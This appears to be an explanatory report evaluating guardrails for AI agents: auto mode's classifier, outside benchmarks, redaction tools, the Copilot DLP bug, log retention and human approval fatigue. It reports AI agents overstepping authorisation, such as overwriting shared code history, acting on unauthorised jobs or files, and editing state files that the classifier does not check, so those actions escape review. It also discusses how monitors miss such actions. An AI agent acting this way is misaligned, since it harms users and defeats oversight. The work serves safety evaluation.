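*AgentTrust*, an open-source guardrail for tool calls, combines its checks in the opposite way from auto mode. It applies fixed rules first, can consult a language model when their verdict is unclear, and keeps the stricter of the two verdicts. The model can add a block but never remove one. This suits systems where missing a risky action does much more harm than interrupting the user. If interruptions would drive users to switch the guardrail off, auto mode's approach is a better fit.

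The 17% miss rate represents about nine of the 52 dangerous actions. With so few cases, its 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 9% to 30%. The miss rate on synthetic cases is more precise, with an interval of about 4% to 7%, but it covers only data leaks. The fast stage's 6.6% doesn't match a whole number of misses out of 52, since three would be 5.8% and four would be 7.7%. Anthropic does not explain this figure, which could be an average over several runs.

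The interval accounts only for chance variation, not for how Anthropic found the 52 cases. Someone had noticed every one of them, so if the classifier tends to miss the same subtle dangers that people miss, its miss rate on all dangerous actions would be higher. Anthropic also used the cases to tune the fast stage and to choose what information the classifier receives. They were therefore not a held-out set, meaning test cases that the people tuning the guardrail have never seen, and the same classifier may do somewhat worse on new cases.

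Anthropic also does not specify whether the 10,000 calls behind the 0.4% false-block rate include file reads and edits that skip the classifier. If half of the calls skipped it, the false-block rate among the calls it checked would be 0.8%. An evaluator should ask for the rate across all calls, which shows how often users are wrongly blocked, and the rate across checked calls, which measures the classifier itself.

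In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier correctly identified the action as dangerous but wrongly concluded that the user had consented to it. For example, a user asked the agent to "clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes). The agent tried to overwrite the code's shared history, and the classifier treated the request as permission. In other cases, it treated an earlier approval as permission for a similar action. Anthropic tried rewording the classifier's instructions but found no version whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

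*Same Operation, Different Permission* (2026) can expose this kind of error because it presents each of its 40 scenarios in four versions with different authorisation, making 160 test cases. A classifier that recognises dangerous operations but ignores permission would return the same verdict on all four versions. The benchmark also includes failed and unusable outputs in the total. One guardrail, PolicyGuard, returned an invalid label in 67 of the 160 cases, and excluding them would have hidden a failure that a working system would have to handle.

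### Eight catches and forty false blocks

Precision depends on how common dangerous calls are, and Anthropic does not report that share for its traffic. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that 10 of 10,000 calls are dangerous. With a miss rate of 17%, the classifier catches about 8 of the 10. It also stops about 40 of the 9,990 harmless calls (0.4%).

Precision = 8.3 ÷ (8.3 + 40) ≈ 17%

Five of every six blocks would therefore stop a harmless action. The uncertainty in the miss rate hardly changes this, since precision stays between about 15% and 19% across the interval from 9% to 30%. Precision depends much more on how common dangerous calls are. It would fall to 2% with one dangerous call in 10,000 and rise to 68% with 100 in 10,000.

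The same calculation shows why Anthropic added the reasoning stage. The fast stage alone would catch about 9 of the 10 dangerous calls but would also block 849 harmless ones, for a precision of 1%. With the reasoning stage added, the classifier would catch one fewer dangerous call but block about 800 fewer harmless ones.

Whether 17% is good enough depends on what happens after a block. In auto mode, the agent usually retries once after a false block, and Anthropic says it usually finds another way to continue. If the same guardrail sent each of its 48 blocks to a security team, the team would investigate 40 false alarms to find 8 real problems. A company that reuses a classifier for alerts should recalculate what false-block rate it can accept.

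Anthropic recommends auto mode mainly for people who would otherwise run Claude Code without any checks. It warns that the classifier is no substitute for careful human review on high-stakes systems, although whether people review carefully in practice would have to be measured separately.

### A test with ambiguous requests

In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), who are outside Anthropic, tested auto mode. They wrote 128 requests for four routine operations tasks: deleting old code branches, cancelling jobs on a computing cluster, restarting faulty services and deleting stored files. The requests varied in how explicit they were, how many targets they might cover and whether the environment was low-risk or high-risk. An answer key listed the targets each request authorised and those the agent had to leave alone.

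Claude Sonnet 4.6 carried out the requests in isolated containers, with stand-ins for the real command-line tools. The researchers extracted 253 actions that changed something. They counted an action as dangerous if it affected any target outside the authorised list, even if the agent was trying to help.

| | Dangerous, stopped | Dangerous, let through | Harmless, stopped | Harmless, let through | Miss rate | False-block rate |
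|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actions the classifier checked (160) | 27 | 64 | 22 | 47 | 70.3% | 31.9% |
| File edits exempt from checking (93) | 0 | 51 | 0 | 42 | 100% | 0% |
| All actions (253) | 27 | 115 | 22 | 89 | 81.0% | 19.8% |

The 95% interval for the overall miss rate is 73.8% to 87.4%, far above the interval for Anthropic's 17% miss rate. The false-block rate was also about fifty times Anthropic's.

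Auto mode stopped 19.0% of the dangerous actions and 19.8% of the harmless ones, so on this set a block gave almost no information about whether the user had authorised the action. The results varied by task, however. For job cancellations, auto mode distinguished usefully between the two, stopping 47% of dangerous actions and 11% of harmless ones. For service restarts, it stopped one of four dangerous actions and 13 of 40 harmless ones, though some of those false blocks were retries of the same command, each counted separately.

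Ji and colleagues also compared whole tasks with and without auto mode. The agent safely completed 29.7% of the 128 tasks without a guardrail and 32.8% with auto mode, a difference of four tasks. They ran each request only once in each condition, so a difference this small could be due to chance.

The study describes auto mode as of April 2026. Willison (2026) reports later outside tests, which concern planted instructions rather than ambiguous requests.

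### Why the miss rates differ

Ji and colleagues warn against comparing their 81% directly with Anthropic's 17%. They describe the 17% as a rate on production traffic, but it comes from the 52 selected actions. Neither set is a random sample, so neither figure is an estimate of how often auto mode misses dangerous actions in everyday use.

The exempt file edits explain part of the gap. When the agent could not find the expected command-line tool, it often edited the file that recorded the system's state. For instance, to delete a stored object, it removed the object's entry from a file in the project folder. Auto mode allows such edits without a check. Of the 142 dangerous actions, 91 (64%) reached the classifier. It stopped 30% of those, or 19% of all 142.

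The test environment probably exaggerates this problem because its state files stood in for real services. On a real cluster, editing a local list would not normally cancel a job. The gap matters more where files in the project folder control outside systems, as in infrastructure-as-code, where engineers define servers and networks in text files. A company that works this way could require a check on edits to those files and exempt ordinary source code.

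The miss rate was still 70% without the exempt edits, so most of the gap has other causes. The most important is probably that Ji and colleagues deliberately placed authorised and unauthorised targets close together. For example, a user might ask the agent to cancel "my stale job for ticket 4812", which authorises cancelling job-dev-4812-a but not job-dev-4812-s. The classifier receives the request and the command but not the list of jobs the agent retrieved, so it may be unable to check which job belongs to the user.

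Ji and colleagues suggest that the classifier reacts to large batches of changes without checking each target. The results fit this explanation. The classifier and the exemption together let through 94% of dangerous actions when requests named a single target, but 78% when requests were broadest. Ji and colleagues caution that the mix of tasks also changed between these groups, and that the trend is weaker within individual tasks.

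A command can also have effects that its text doesn't show. *Shall We Approve?* (2026) describes two commands that auto mode allowed because they were exactly what the user had requested. One ran a deployment tool that also overwrote a source file, and the other ran a database update that also dropped three tables.

The paper's alternative first runs the command in a sandbox, an isolated copy of the environment, and gives the approving model a short report of what changed. For the database update, the report showed that the database had shrunk from 32 to 20 kilobytes, so the approving model blocked the command. The agent then made a backup and ran only the part it needed. The median report was 0.9 kilobytes, compared with 62.5 for the full trace, and the sandbox added about half a second to each allowed command. This method can only reveal effects that the sandbox reproduces, so it would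 be harder to apply to an email or a payment.

### How the labels affect the result

Some of the disagreement may be about policy rather than the classifier's accuracy. In the vaguest requests, Ji and colleagues have the user say that a stale job "could use attention", and they count this as permission to cancel it. Under Anthropic's stricter instructions, "can we fix this?" is a question rather than an order. If the classifier blocks the cancellation, it follows Anthropic's policy, but Ji and colleagues count the block as false.

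The answer key also assumes that users authorise action only on their own jobs, even when the broadest requests refer to "the stale jobs" instead of "my stale jobs". That may be the safest reading, though another evaluator could reasonably label the same action differently. Evaluators should write down such choices before the test, because a classifier's decisions cannot match two conflicting policies.

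Claude Opus, a language model, used the answer key to label the 253 actions. A person independently labelled 50 of them and agreed with the model on 44. Ji and colleagues report that reversing the six disputed labels would lower the miss rate only from 81.0% to 79.6%. This understates the possible error, because the same rate of disagreement across all 253 actions would affect about 30 labels. Even if all 30 corrections favoured auto mode as much as possible, the miss rate would still be about 69%, so labelling errors alone cannot explain the gap.

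The agent, the classifier and the labelling model all came from Anthropic, so they might share blind spots. The answer key limits this risk because the labelling model did not have to decide which targets the user had authorised. The risk would be greater in a test that asked one model, without an answer key, whether another's action was dangerous.

### Whether jailbreak scores predict performance on tool calls

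A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to ignore its safety rules. *TraceSafe* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) examined whether jailbreak scores also predict how well a model judges tool calls, which matters to companies that might rely on those scores to choose a guardrail. The study tested 13 general-purpose language models and seven specialised guardrails, but no Claude models, so its results do not describe auto mode's classifier.

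TraceSafe-Bench tests whether a guardrail can tell if a trace of an agent's actions is safe. To build it, the researchers collected traces in which agents had completed tasks without error, then used a program to introduce a fault into one step of each. For example, the program might add a password to a request for a weather forecast and cut off the trace there. Because the program introduced each fault, the researchers knew where it was without asking a model or a person to label the finished trace. The test set contains 90 traces for each of 12 kinds of fault.

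Performance on TraceSafe-Bench had almost no correlation with resistance to jailbreaks (0.05, where 1 is a perfect correlation and 0 means no linear relationship). It correlated much more strongly with scores on a test of reading structured data (0.80) and a coding test (0.63). Chen and colleagues conclude that a model has to understand the nested fields of a tool call before it can judge whether the call is dangerous.

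The jailbreak test measured whether a model resisted jailbreak prompts itself, which is a different skill from recognising them in someone else's input. The sample was also small. If the correlation was calculated from the 13 general-purpose models, its 95% interval runs from about −0.5 to 0.6, so a moderate relationship remains possible. How the researchers built the test may also have strengthened the link with structured data. They note that the faults guardrails caught most often left visible irregularities in the data, such as an exposed password or a tool name that did not exist. In real use, a dangerous action such as cancelling a colleague's job may be well formed.

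The results for specialised guardrails are more direct evidence that skill with text does not carry over to traces. When Chen and colleagues asked for a verdict of safe or unsafe, the guardrail based on Llama 3 caught fewer than a fifth of the faulty traces, although it wrongly flagged only about 2.5% of the clean ones. Some general-purpose models made the opposite error. The small model Qwen3-1.7B flagged 99% of the faulty traces but also every clean one, so its verdicts were useless. TraceSafe-Bench includes minor technical faults, such as a missing data type in a tool's description, so a miss on this benchmark is often less serious than one in Anthropic's tests.

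The wording of the question also had a large effect. Qwen3-14B flagged about 86% of clean traces when it could answer only "safe" or "unsafe". When it could choose between "benign" and four broad types of risk, it flagged 16% of clean traces and still caught 83% of faulty ones. Changing the classifier's prompt may therefore change its error rates as much as replacing the model.

That best result, a miss rate of 17%, matches auto mode's on the 52 real actions. But if 10 in 10,000 calls were dangerous, a classifier with a false-block rate of 16% would stop about 1,600 harmless calls, forty times as many as auto mode would. Its precision would be 0.5%. The two test sets are too different to rank the classifiers, but the difference in false blocks shows why a miss rate alone is not enough to choose between them.

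### When the guardrail's maker writes the test

Developers often test a guardrail on cases they wrote themselves. In *ToolSafe*, Mou, Xue and colleagues built both TS-Bench, a benchmark for unsafe tool calls, and TS-Guard, a guardrail model to detect them. Even if researchers are careful, this can favour the guardrail, because it and the test may reflect the same idea of what is dangerous. In *TraceSafe*, by contrast, all seven specialised guardrails came from other organisations.

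*AgentTrust* has one author, Chenglin Yang, who wrote the guardrail and both of its test sets and offers commercial licences for the software. Yang is unusually open about this. The guardrail gave the expected verdict in 95.0% of the 300 scenarios in the first set. Four extra rules that recognise invented web domains in the test raised this to 97.0%. Yang uses the lower figure as the main result because no real deployment would include those rules.

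The guardrail scored 96.7% on the second set, which has 630 scenarios. Yang describes this set as independently constructed, but the result comes from a patched version of the rules, and Yang does not claim that it tests unseen cases. A buyer could get stronger evidence by having someone else write new scenarios after the rules are final.

The accuracy figures also combine errors with different consequences. An accuracy of 95% on 300 scenarios means 15 wrong verdicts. If half the scenarios were dangerous, the miss rate could range from zero, if all 15 errors were unnecessary warnings or blocks, to 10%, if all 15 let a dangerous action through.

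## Removing sensitive data without destroying the evidence

A classifier like auto mode's gives one verdict on each action, but a redactor decides separately about every name, number and address in a text, so it can fail in part, for example by missing one phone number on a page. Redaction also affects the company's records. If the guardrail removes a bank account number before the software writes the log, nobody can check later which account the agent tried to pay.

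### How a redactor finds and replaces data

Presidio, an open-source framework that Microsoft originally developed, anonymizes text in two steps. According to Presidio's *Text anonymization*, an analyzer locates the personal data and an anonymizer then changes it. For example, the purchasing agent might open a supplier's file containing the line "Ask for Maria Keller, phone 555-0142, before paying invoice 4471".

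The analyzer runs a set of recognisers over the line. Some match patterns, such as the digits and dashes of a phone number. Others look words up in a list or test a checksum, since some digits in a card or bank account number are calculated from the rest. Names have no fixed pattern, so these recognisers can find Maria Keller only if her name is on a list. For names, Presidio uses a named-entity model, which has learned from examples to mark words that refer to people, places or organisations.

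Presidio gives every match a type, a position and a confidence score between 0 and 1, and drops matches that score below a threshold. A lower threshold catches more personal data but also more harmless text, as Presidio's documentation acknowledges. The software company deepset uses a default of 0.35 in its Presidio add-on for AI pipelines, while *Redacting Personal Data* (Yashwant, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) used 0.4. An auditor therefore can't repeat a company's redaction knowing only that it uses Presidio, and also needs the software version, the language model, the threshold and any custom lists.

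The anonymizer can delete a value, mask it with asterisks, replace it with a label, hash it or encrypt it. If it replaces every name with the same label, a reader can no longer tell people apart. Yashwant and colleagues number their labels instead, so that the same value always gets the same label, such as [PERSON_1]. A log with numbered labels can still show that the person who requested an order also approved it.

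The redaction scheme replaces "Andre Kowalczyk" with [PERSON_1] but "Andre" on its own with [PERSON_2], so an auditor could conclude that two people had handled an order when only one had.

Another option is to replace the sensitive value with an invented one of the same type. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (Larson and Leach, 2026) does this to scanned documents in a public dataset, matching the font and even the scanning noise. Researchers can still use the pages to test software that extracts dates or addresses, and anyone who finds a Social Security number the process missed can't be sure it is real. In an audit log, though, an invented date that looks real is worse than a visible gap.

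### Recall by type of data

Yashwant and colleagues, who work at the staffing company ManpowerGroup, tested four redactors on 100 synthetic résumés containing 900 pieces of personal data. A redactor that used only patterns and the résumé owner's name caught 88.9%. It missed all 100 referees' names because it wasn't given them in advance. Presidio and two hybrids of patterns and a named-entity model caught all 900. The faster hybrid took about 13 milliseconds per résumé, compared with 38 for Presidio.

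The perfect scores are weaker evidence than they seem. All the résumés followed one layout, and their 100 referees shared just five names, so the test shows only that the model recognised those five.

Larson and Leach used real documents in which people had marked the sensitive data by hand. Most were scanned paper from lawsuits against American tobacco companies. On 1,773 of these documents, Presidio found 97% of those with a Social Security number, Google's tool 93%, Amazon's 77% and Microsoft Azure's language service 70%. Every tool missed the same seven of the eleven types of sensitive data that the researchers recorded. The tools could find addresses and phone numbers but could not tell a home address from an office one.

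Hsu and Berlin (2026), in *Broad and Efficient PII Detection with Unified Labels*, compared a small detector they built at Cisco with three larger ones, but not with Presidio. They set each detector's threshold for each type of data so that it wrongly flagged at most 0.1% of 100,000 real chatbot conversations. The Cisco detector covers 12 types, so it could wrongly flag up to 1.2% of conversations in total. Hsu and Berlin then measured recall on two public test sets. The table gives results from one of them, AI4Privacy, for the Cisco detector and NVIDIA's version of GLiNER, a family of models that find named items in text.

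| Type of data | Cisco, new labels | Cisco, original labels | NVIDIA, new labels | NVIDIA, original labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Email address | 99.9% | 100% | 98.3% | 98.3% |
| Credit card number | 97.6% | 95.5% | 68.5% | 57.3% |
| Phone number | 90.4% | 79.7% | 80.8% | 74.3% |
| Tax number | 85.4% | 39.4% | 63.7% | 24.3% |
| Social Security number | 92.3% | 23.7% | 49.4% | 12.6% |

The two columns for each detector compare the same output on the same texts with different sets of labels. Hsu and Berlin had a language model relabel the test set under their own definitions, which require some context for an ambiguous number. For example, the original labels treated a code in "Don't forget to bring your YV9022888!" as a passport number, although nothing in the sentence mentions a passport. Two other language models reviewed a sample of the disputed labels and agreed with the new ones in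 68% and 72% of cases.

Which set of labels is better depends on the company's policy. A company that wants to flag only clear disclosures can use the new labels. If it wants to remove anything that might be an identity number, the original labels fit better, and by that measure the Cisco detector misses three-quarters of the Social Security numbers.

Detection also varied by language. Of the card, Social Security and tax numbers that both sets of labels recognised, the Cisco detector found 98.9% in German texts but only about 65% in Hindi and Telugu. Hsu and Berlin also found that when the other detectors missed an identifier, they had usually flagged it as the wrong type. If a guardrail blocks tax numbers but only monitors phone numbers, a tax number flagged as a phone number still gets through.

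A low score can also come from invalid test data. In *PIIBench* (2026), which combines several public datasets, Presidio found none of the 23 credit card numbers in the test sample. The numbers may have been invented and failed Presidio's checksum, in which case Presidio would detect real card numbers more reliably. An evaluator should check whether the test values are valid before rejecting the tool.

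### Why 99% recall still leaks

Recall counts items, but a person whose data leaks is harmed by a single miss. If a redactor catches each item with probability r, and its errors are independent, the chance that a document with n sensitive items leaks at least one is

1 − rⁿ.

At 99% recall, a redactor has about an 18% chance (1 − 0.99²⁰) of missing at least one item in a document with 20 sensitive items. Reducing that chance to 1% would require 99.95% recall. The risk is higher in longer documents. *RedactionBench* (Brynjólfsson, Jayakrishnan and colleagues, 2026) is a set of 200 hand-annotated documents, with a median of 108 annotated items per document. If all 108 items were sensitive, 99% recall would leave a leak in about two-thirds of such documents.

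Errors are rarely independent, however. If a redactor fails to recognise an unusual name, it may miss all ten mentions of that name in one document and none elsewhere. Fewer documents then leak than the formula predicts, but each leak is larger. The formula can also underestimate how many documents leak. In Yashwant and colleagues' test, a pattern-based redactor caught eight of the nine items in every résumé but missed the referee's name. The formula predicts a leak in 65% of the résumés, but all 100 leaked. Evaluators should therefore count leaking documents directly instead of deriving the number from recall.

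Evaluators should also count the leaked items. *De-identification of child protection intake reports using relationship-based replacement (DI-REBAR)* found a recall of 92% for names, 99% for addresses and about 61% for hospitals. It concluded that recall on names, addresses and phone numbers was high enough to mitigate the risk effectively. But the test reports contained 7,464 names, so roughly 600 were left in the text. That seems too many to release in records about children at risk without a further check.

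### When redaction removes too much

A redactor that deleted every word would have perfect recall, so Yashwant and colleagues also checked whether 600 business terms, such as skills and employers, survived redaction. All four redactors kept every term. The three that used a language model needed a list of exceptions to do so, because the model labeled the "jack" in "pallet jack" as a person. The researchers warn that each project needs its own list, so a company shouldn't expect the same result when it first redacts new documents.

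*Reconstruction of Personally Identifiable Information from Proprietary Data in Supervised Fine-Tuned Models* (2026) reports that Presidio caught 99% of people's names in medical and legal texts, but only 69% of what it masked as names were names. The other 31% were something else, perhaps drugs or court cases named after people. *Benchmarking transformer-based models for medical record de-identification* tested language models on 3,650 British clinical records and found that smaller ones often removed too much or added content that wasn't in the original. Software that only marks positions in the original text cannot add content.

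Over-redaction can also disable another guardrail. If the purchasing agent orders from Keller Filters, a redactor might replace "Keller" with [PERSON_1], and the check against the list of approved suppliers would fail. The supplier check should read the order from the purchasing system, where the name is intact, and the redactor should change only the copy sent to the model or the log.

*RedactionBench* combines both kinds of error in one score. The score is the coverage of items that must always be removed, divided by the number of those items plus penalties for removing harmless text or cutting in the wrong place. A redactor that removes nine of ten required items and damages three harmless passages scores 9 ÷ (10 + 3), or 0.69. One that removes seven and damages nothing scores 0.70, although it leaks three times as much. The most capable general-purpose models averaged 0.71, and OpenAI's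 small Privacy Filter averaged 0.58. These scores can help a company choose which tools to try, but it should measure leaks and damage separately before it buys one.

People disagree about what counts as too much. In the same study, 85 participants removed 89.4% of the items that the benchmark marked as mandatory, but only 47.7% of those whose sensitivity depended on context. Some participants removed nearly all of the context-dependent items and others hardly any. The written policy has to settle such cases before anyone labels them, as with the ambiguous requests in the auto mode test.

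### The rule that Copilot did not apply

These measurements hold only if the software applies its rule to every text. In early 2026, Microsoft 365 Copilot Chat, an assistant that answers questions from a company's emails and documents, summarised emails that companies had labelled confidential. The companies had set a data loss prevention (DLP) rule that should have excluded material with that label from Copilot's processing.

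Microsoft tracked the fault as CW1226324. Its customer notice, quoted in TechRadar's *Microsoft admits an Office bug exposed confidential user emails to Copilot*, confirms that Copilot Chat was incorrectly processing emails with a confidential label. ITPro's *Microsoft Copilot bug saw AI snoop on confidential emails* reports that Microsoft blamed a code issue that let Copilot pick up messages from the Sent Items and Drafts folders. Inboxes were unaffected.

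Press accounts agree that the fault was first noticed on 21 January 2026, but it may have begun earlier, and CPO Magazine calls its start date unclear. Microsoft began rolling out a fix in early February, and the news site Bleeping Computer made the fault public on 18 February. Knutsson reports in *Why the Microsoft 365 Copilot bug matters for data security* that Microsoft had not disclosed how many organisations the fault affected.

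Microsoft told ITPro that nobody gained access to information they weren't already authorised to see. This limits the harm, since the emails were the user's own. But Copilot still processed emails that the DLP rule should have stopped it from processing. A summary could also reach more people than the email did, for instance if the user pasted it into a document without the label.

According to the same statement, Microsoft's "access controls and data protection policies remained intact". That may well be true of the settings. An administrator who opened the DLP console during those weeks would probably have found the right rule switched on, with the right label. The fault was in the code that should have applied the rule to two folders. A screenshot of the settings is therefore evidence that a company configured a control, but only a test can show that the control works.

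The opposite gap also occurs when a file is labelled "Highly Confidential" but no Copilot rule applies to that label, as Bertram (2026) warns in *Stop Copilot Summarizing Confidential Files with Purview DLP*. The tutorial recommends asking Copilot the same question before and after switching on the rule and comparing the answers. It also tests routes the rule may not cover, such as citations and files that users upload with a prompt.

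Telkom University's *Code Error Allowed Copilot Chat to Expose Confidential Information* describes a similar test. An administrator sent a labelled message about an invented "Project Bunny" and asked Copilot about it. Copilot replied that it had found a reference but couldn't disclose the content, which is how the rule should work. But Microsoft's notice listed the administrator's organisation as affected, and the administrator had been unaware of the problem.

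A better test would place a labelled email in every kind of folder, including Drafts, give each email a different invented project name, and ask the AI system about each one every day. If the system summarized any of them, the rule would have failed, and the project name would identify the folder. The test has to continue after the rule first passes, because the vendor can change the code without the customer changing any settings.

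### What the log should keep

A company affected by the Copilot fault would want to know which emails Copilot had summarised and for whom. If its log contains the full answers, the log is another copy of the confidential text, and engineers without access to the mailboxes may be able to read it. But if the log contains only "[CONFIDENTIAL]", an investigator can't tell whether a summary revealed planned redundancies or only lunch plans.

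Yashwant and colleagues point out that personal data in a prompt reaches the model provider, the application's logs and the system that stores traces. They redact the prompt before it leaves the company's service, so all three receive placeholders instead. This protects the logs, but any personal data that the redaction misses still reaches all three.

Redaction tools can create such copies themselves. Microsoft's documentation describes a Presidio feature that traces how the analyzer reached each decision. The trace helps an auditor understand why the tool removed a word, but an evaluator should check whether the trace also stores that word.

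Suppose the purchasing agent receives an invoice with a new bank account number. The guardrail compares the number with the one on file and blocks the payment because they differ. An auditor wants to confirm that the numbers differed, but the log should not expose either one.

Hashing doesn't keep short identifiers such as account numbers secret. A hash is a fixed-length code that software computes from a value and that nobody can convert back directly. The same account number always gives the same hash, so two different hashes prove that the accounts differed. But anyone can hash every possible value and look for a match. There are only a billion nine-digit Social Security numbers. A German account number has at most ten digits, which leaves ten billion possibilities if the bank is known. A modern graphics card can try them all in seconds. Adding random characters to the value before hashing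 doesn't help if the log stores those characters alongside the hash.

A keyed hash also uses a secret key in the calculation, so a thief who has only the log cannot test guesses. Someone who holds the key still can, so the people who read the log should not have the key. The software must put each value in a standard form before hashing it, because an account number with spaces gives a different hash from the same number without them. Changing the key every month makes it harder to follow one person through the records over time, but it prevents an auditor from noticing that the same account appeared in January and in March.

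Reversible tokens let an authorised person recover the original value. *SurrogateShield* (2026) replaces personal data with invented values before a prompt reaches the model, then restores the originals in the reply. It keeps an encrypted table of the replacements for each conversation. Presidio can instead encrypt each value in place. In both designs, an investigator can recover a single account number and leave the rest of the record masked. A thief who obtained the table and its key could recover every value in it.

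The company can also encrypt the whole original text and store it apart from the everyday log, under a different key. This preserves the most evidence, including passages that the redactor deleted by mistake.

| What the company keeps | Can an auditor confirm that the accounts differed? | Can anyone recover the account number? | Can an auditor find text removed by mistake? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numbered placeholders | Yes, within one run | No | No |
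| Keyed hashes | Yes, while the key stays the same | Only by guessing, with the key | No |
| Reversible tokens | Yes | Yes, with the table or key | Yes |
| Encrypted original | Yes, after decryption | Yes, with the key | Yes |

An item that the redactor misses stays in the everyday log as plain text under any of the first three methods. The same happens if the company encrypts the original but also keeps a redacted copy for daily use. For especially sensitive material, the everyday log could leave out the text and keep only the decision record and a reference to the encrypted original.

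Encryption also makes deletion easier. If a company destroys the only key to a text, every copy becomes unreadable, including those in old backups, and the rest of the record is unchanged. The company has to plan its keys in advance, because with a single key for the whole log, it could not delete one person's data without losing everyone's. A separate key for each month works well for deleting data on a fixed date, and a separate key for each person works well for individual requests. The company also needs a rule for messages that name two people when only one of them asks for deletion.

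### How long to keep it

Article 5 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires the personal data in such a log to be adequate, relevant and limited to what is necessary for its purpose (data minimisation). A company may keep the data in a form that identifies people only for as long as that purpose requires (storage limitation). The article sets no number of days, so the company has to state a purpose for each kind of record and justify how long it keeps it.

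These rules still apply to a log that uses keyed hashes or tokens. Under the regulation, such data is pseudonymised, and it is still personal data for the company that holds the key or the table. Destroying the key changes this only if no one could still identify the person by means they are reasonably likely to use. A record that shows a purchase by [PERSON_1] on a day when only one buyer was at work may still identify that buyer.

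Companies also have good reasons to keep more data. Article 5 requires them to be able to demonstrate that they follow its rules, which is difficult without records. The right to erasure has exceptions for legal obligations and legal claims, and other laws set minimum retention periods for some logs. Keeping more can also benefit the people whose data appears in the log. A supplier who believes the guardrail wrongly blocked an invoice has little chance of proving it if the company has deleted the invoice's details.

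Faults also tend to surface late. A company that kept its Copilot logs for 14 days and learned of the fault from the press on 18 February would have had no entries from before 4 February. Microsoft was probably already rolling out the fix by then, so most of the evidence of what Copilot had summarised would have been gone.

A reasonable compromise is to keep the originals for less time than the decision records. For example, the company could keep encrypted originals for 90 days and decision records with keyed hashes for two years, and suspend deletion for the runs involved when someone reports an incident. Opening an original should require a stated reason and approval from someone outside the team that runs the agent, and the system should log each opening. During the 90 days, a reviewer could also compare a random sample of originals with the redacted copies to estimate how often redaction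 misses sensitive data in the company's own documents, which no public benchmark can measure.

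## Whether people catch dangerous actions when asked to approve them

When a guardrail holds an action for approval, the miss rate depends on the person who answers. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment that measured this rate. The company hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor to work in a test environment built for the study. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a plainly dangerous command instead of its usual text. Only the text had changed, so approving the prompt did no damage. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour.

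Testers blocked 143 of the 1,053 commands (13.6%). Auto mode's classifier, the model that checks Claude Code's riskier tool calls, blocked 937 of the same commands (89%), including 800 that a tester had approved. Testers blocked only six commands that the classifier had allowed.

| | Tester blocked | Tester approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier blocked | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Classifier allowed | 6 | 110 | 116 |
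| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

The testers would have added little as a second check. Blocking every command that either the tester or the classifier objected to would have stopped 943, only six more than the classifier alone. If the testers' errors had been independent of the classifier's, they would have caught about 16 of the 116 commands the classifier missed. Those commands were apparently harder for people too, so an evaluator should not multiply two miss rates to estimate what a combined check would let through.

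Testers also did worse as sessions went on, blocking about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early but only about 5% of those that came after 50 or more prompts. The classifier's rate stayed flat. This decline among testers is usually called approval fatigue, in which people who have approved many requests stop reading new ones closely.

Anthropic sees a similar pattern among its customers, who approve 97% of the prompts for individual actions. A perfect reviewer would do the same if 97% of the requests were harmless, so that figure alone doesn't prove carelessness. But users reject 39% of plans, in which Claude describes how it would do a task. Some of them may just want a different design, but the higher rejection rate suggests that people read a request more closely when it is infrequent and describes something they care about.

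### How far the comparison holds

Anthropic sells Claude Code and published these results to explain why it was making auto mode the default, so other researchers should repeat the experiment, preferably with developers working on their own projects. The testers had no code or data of their own at risk, and someone whose own database was in danger might read more carefully. But the testers probably looked better than ordinary users would, because they knew they were being evaluated and the command was plainly dangerous, whereas many real mistakes are subtle.

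Differences between testers, as well as fatigue, could explain some of the decline over a session. Anthropic does not say how it chose the position of the dangerous prompt. If the prompt appeared after a fixed time, testers who clicked quickly would have answered more prompts before seeing it, so the results for later positions would come more from fast clickers.

Anthropic's most important omission is the false-block rate, which it doesn't report for either side. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) treats monitoring as a signal-detection task, in which a person has to pick out the cues that matter. If the testers refused harmless commands at the same 13.6% rate as dangerous ones, their refusals carried no information about which commands were dangerous. If they refused only 1% of harmless commands, they could tell the two kinds apart but approved far too readily.

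Neither the 0.4% from Anthropic's internal traffic nor the 31.9% from Ji and colleagues' ambiguous requests can substitute for the missing figure for the classifier, because both tests used an earlier version of auto mode and different commands.

Anthropic also examined real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Among sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of auto mode sessions. This fits the experiment, but a model graded the harm, and users chose their own mode. Those who kept manual approval may work on more sensitive systems, where the same mistake does more harm.

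Still, these weaknesses can't easily explain a gap of 75 percentage points. The experiment is good evidence that people miss most of the plainly dangerous commands that arrive in a stream of routine prompts. It is much weaker evidence about a manager who receives two approval requests a week.

### A test with fewer prompts and plainer wording

A smaller study does measure both kinds of error. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, recruited people who did not work in software and fixed the main analysis before collecting the data. The 113 participants in the final sample supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions involving email, a trip to the airport and the paperwork afterwards. The day's goals required 11 of these actions. The other seven overreached by going beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading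 private messages or buying travel insurance.

Participants worked under one of three designs. In the first, they approved or refused every action. In the second, a language model allowed some actions and sent the rest to the participant. In the third, participants first chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing, deleting, and reading private information. The software then applied those rules.

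| | Approval of every action | Review by a model | Rules written by the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Average number of prompts | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Overreaching actions blocked | 60% | 54% | 40% |
| Overreaching actions approved when prompted | 40% | 46% | 67% |
| Average time spent, including writing rules | 142 s | 120 s | 129 s |

User-written rules gave the weakest protection. After adjustment, they blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than approval of every action (95% interval 8.1 to 32.1). They also blocked 14.5 points less than review by a model, but that difference was no longer statistically significant after Yan corrected for multiple comparisons.

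The rules were weak mainly because most of them left the decision to participants, who chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules. Most overreaching actions therefore came back to participants as prompts, and they approved two-thirds of those. Participants had approved 133 of the 148 overreaching actions that went ahead in this group. Participants were also prompted 56 times about actions they had said beforehand the agent should never take, and they approved 24 of them.

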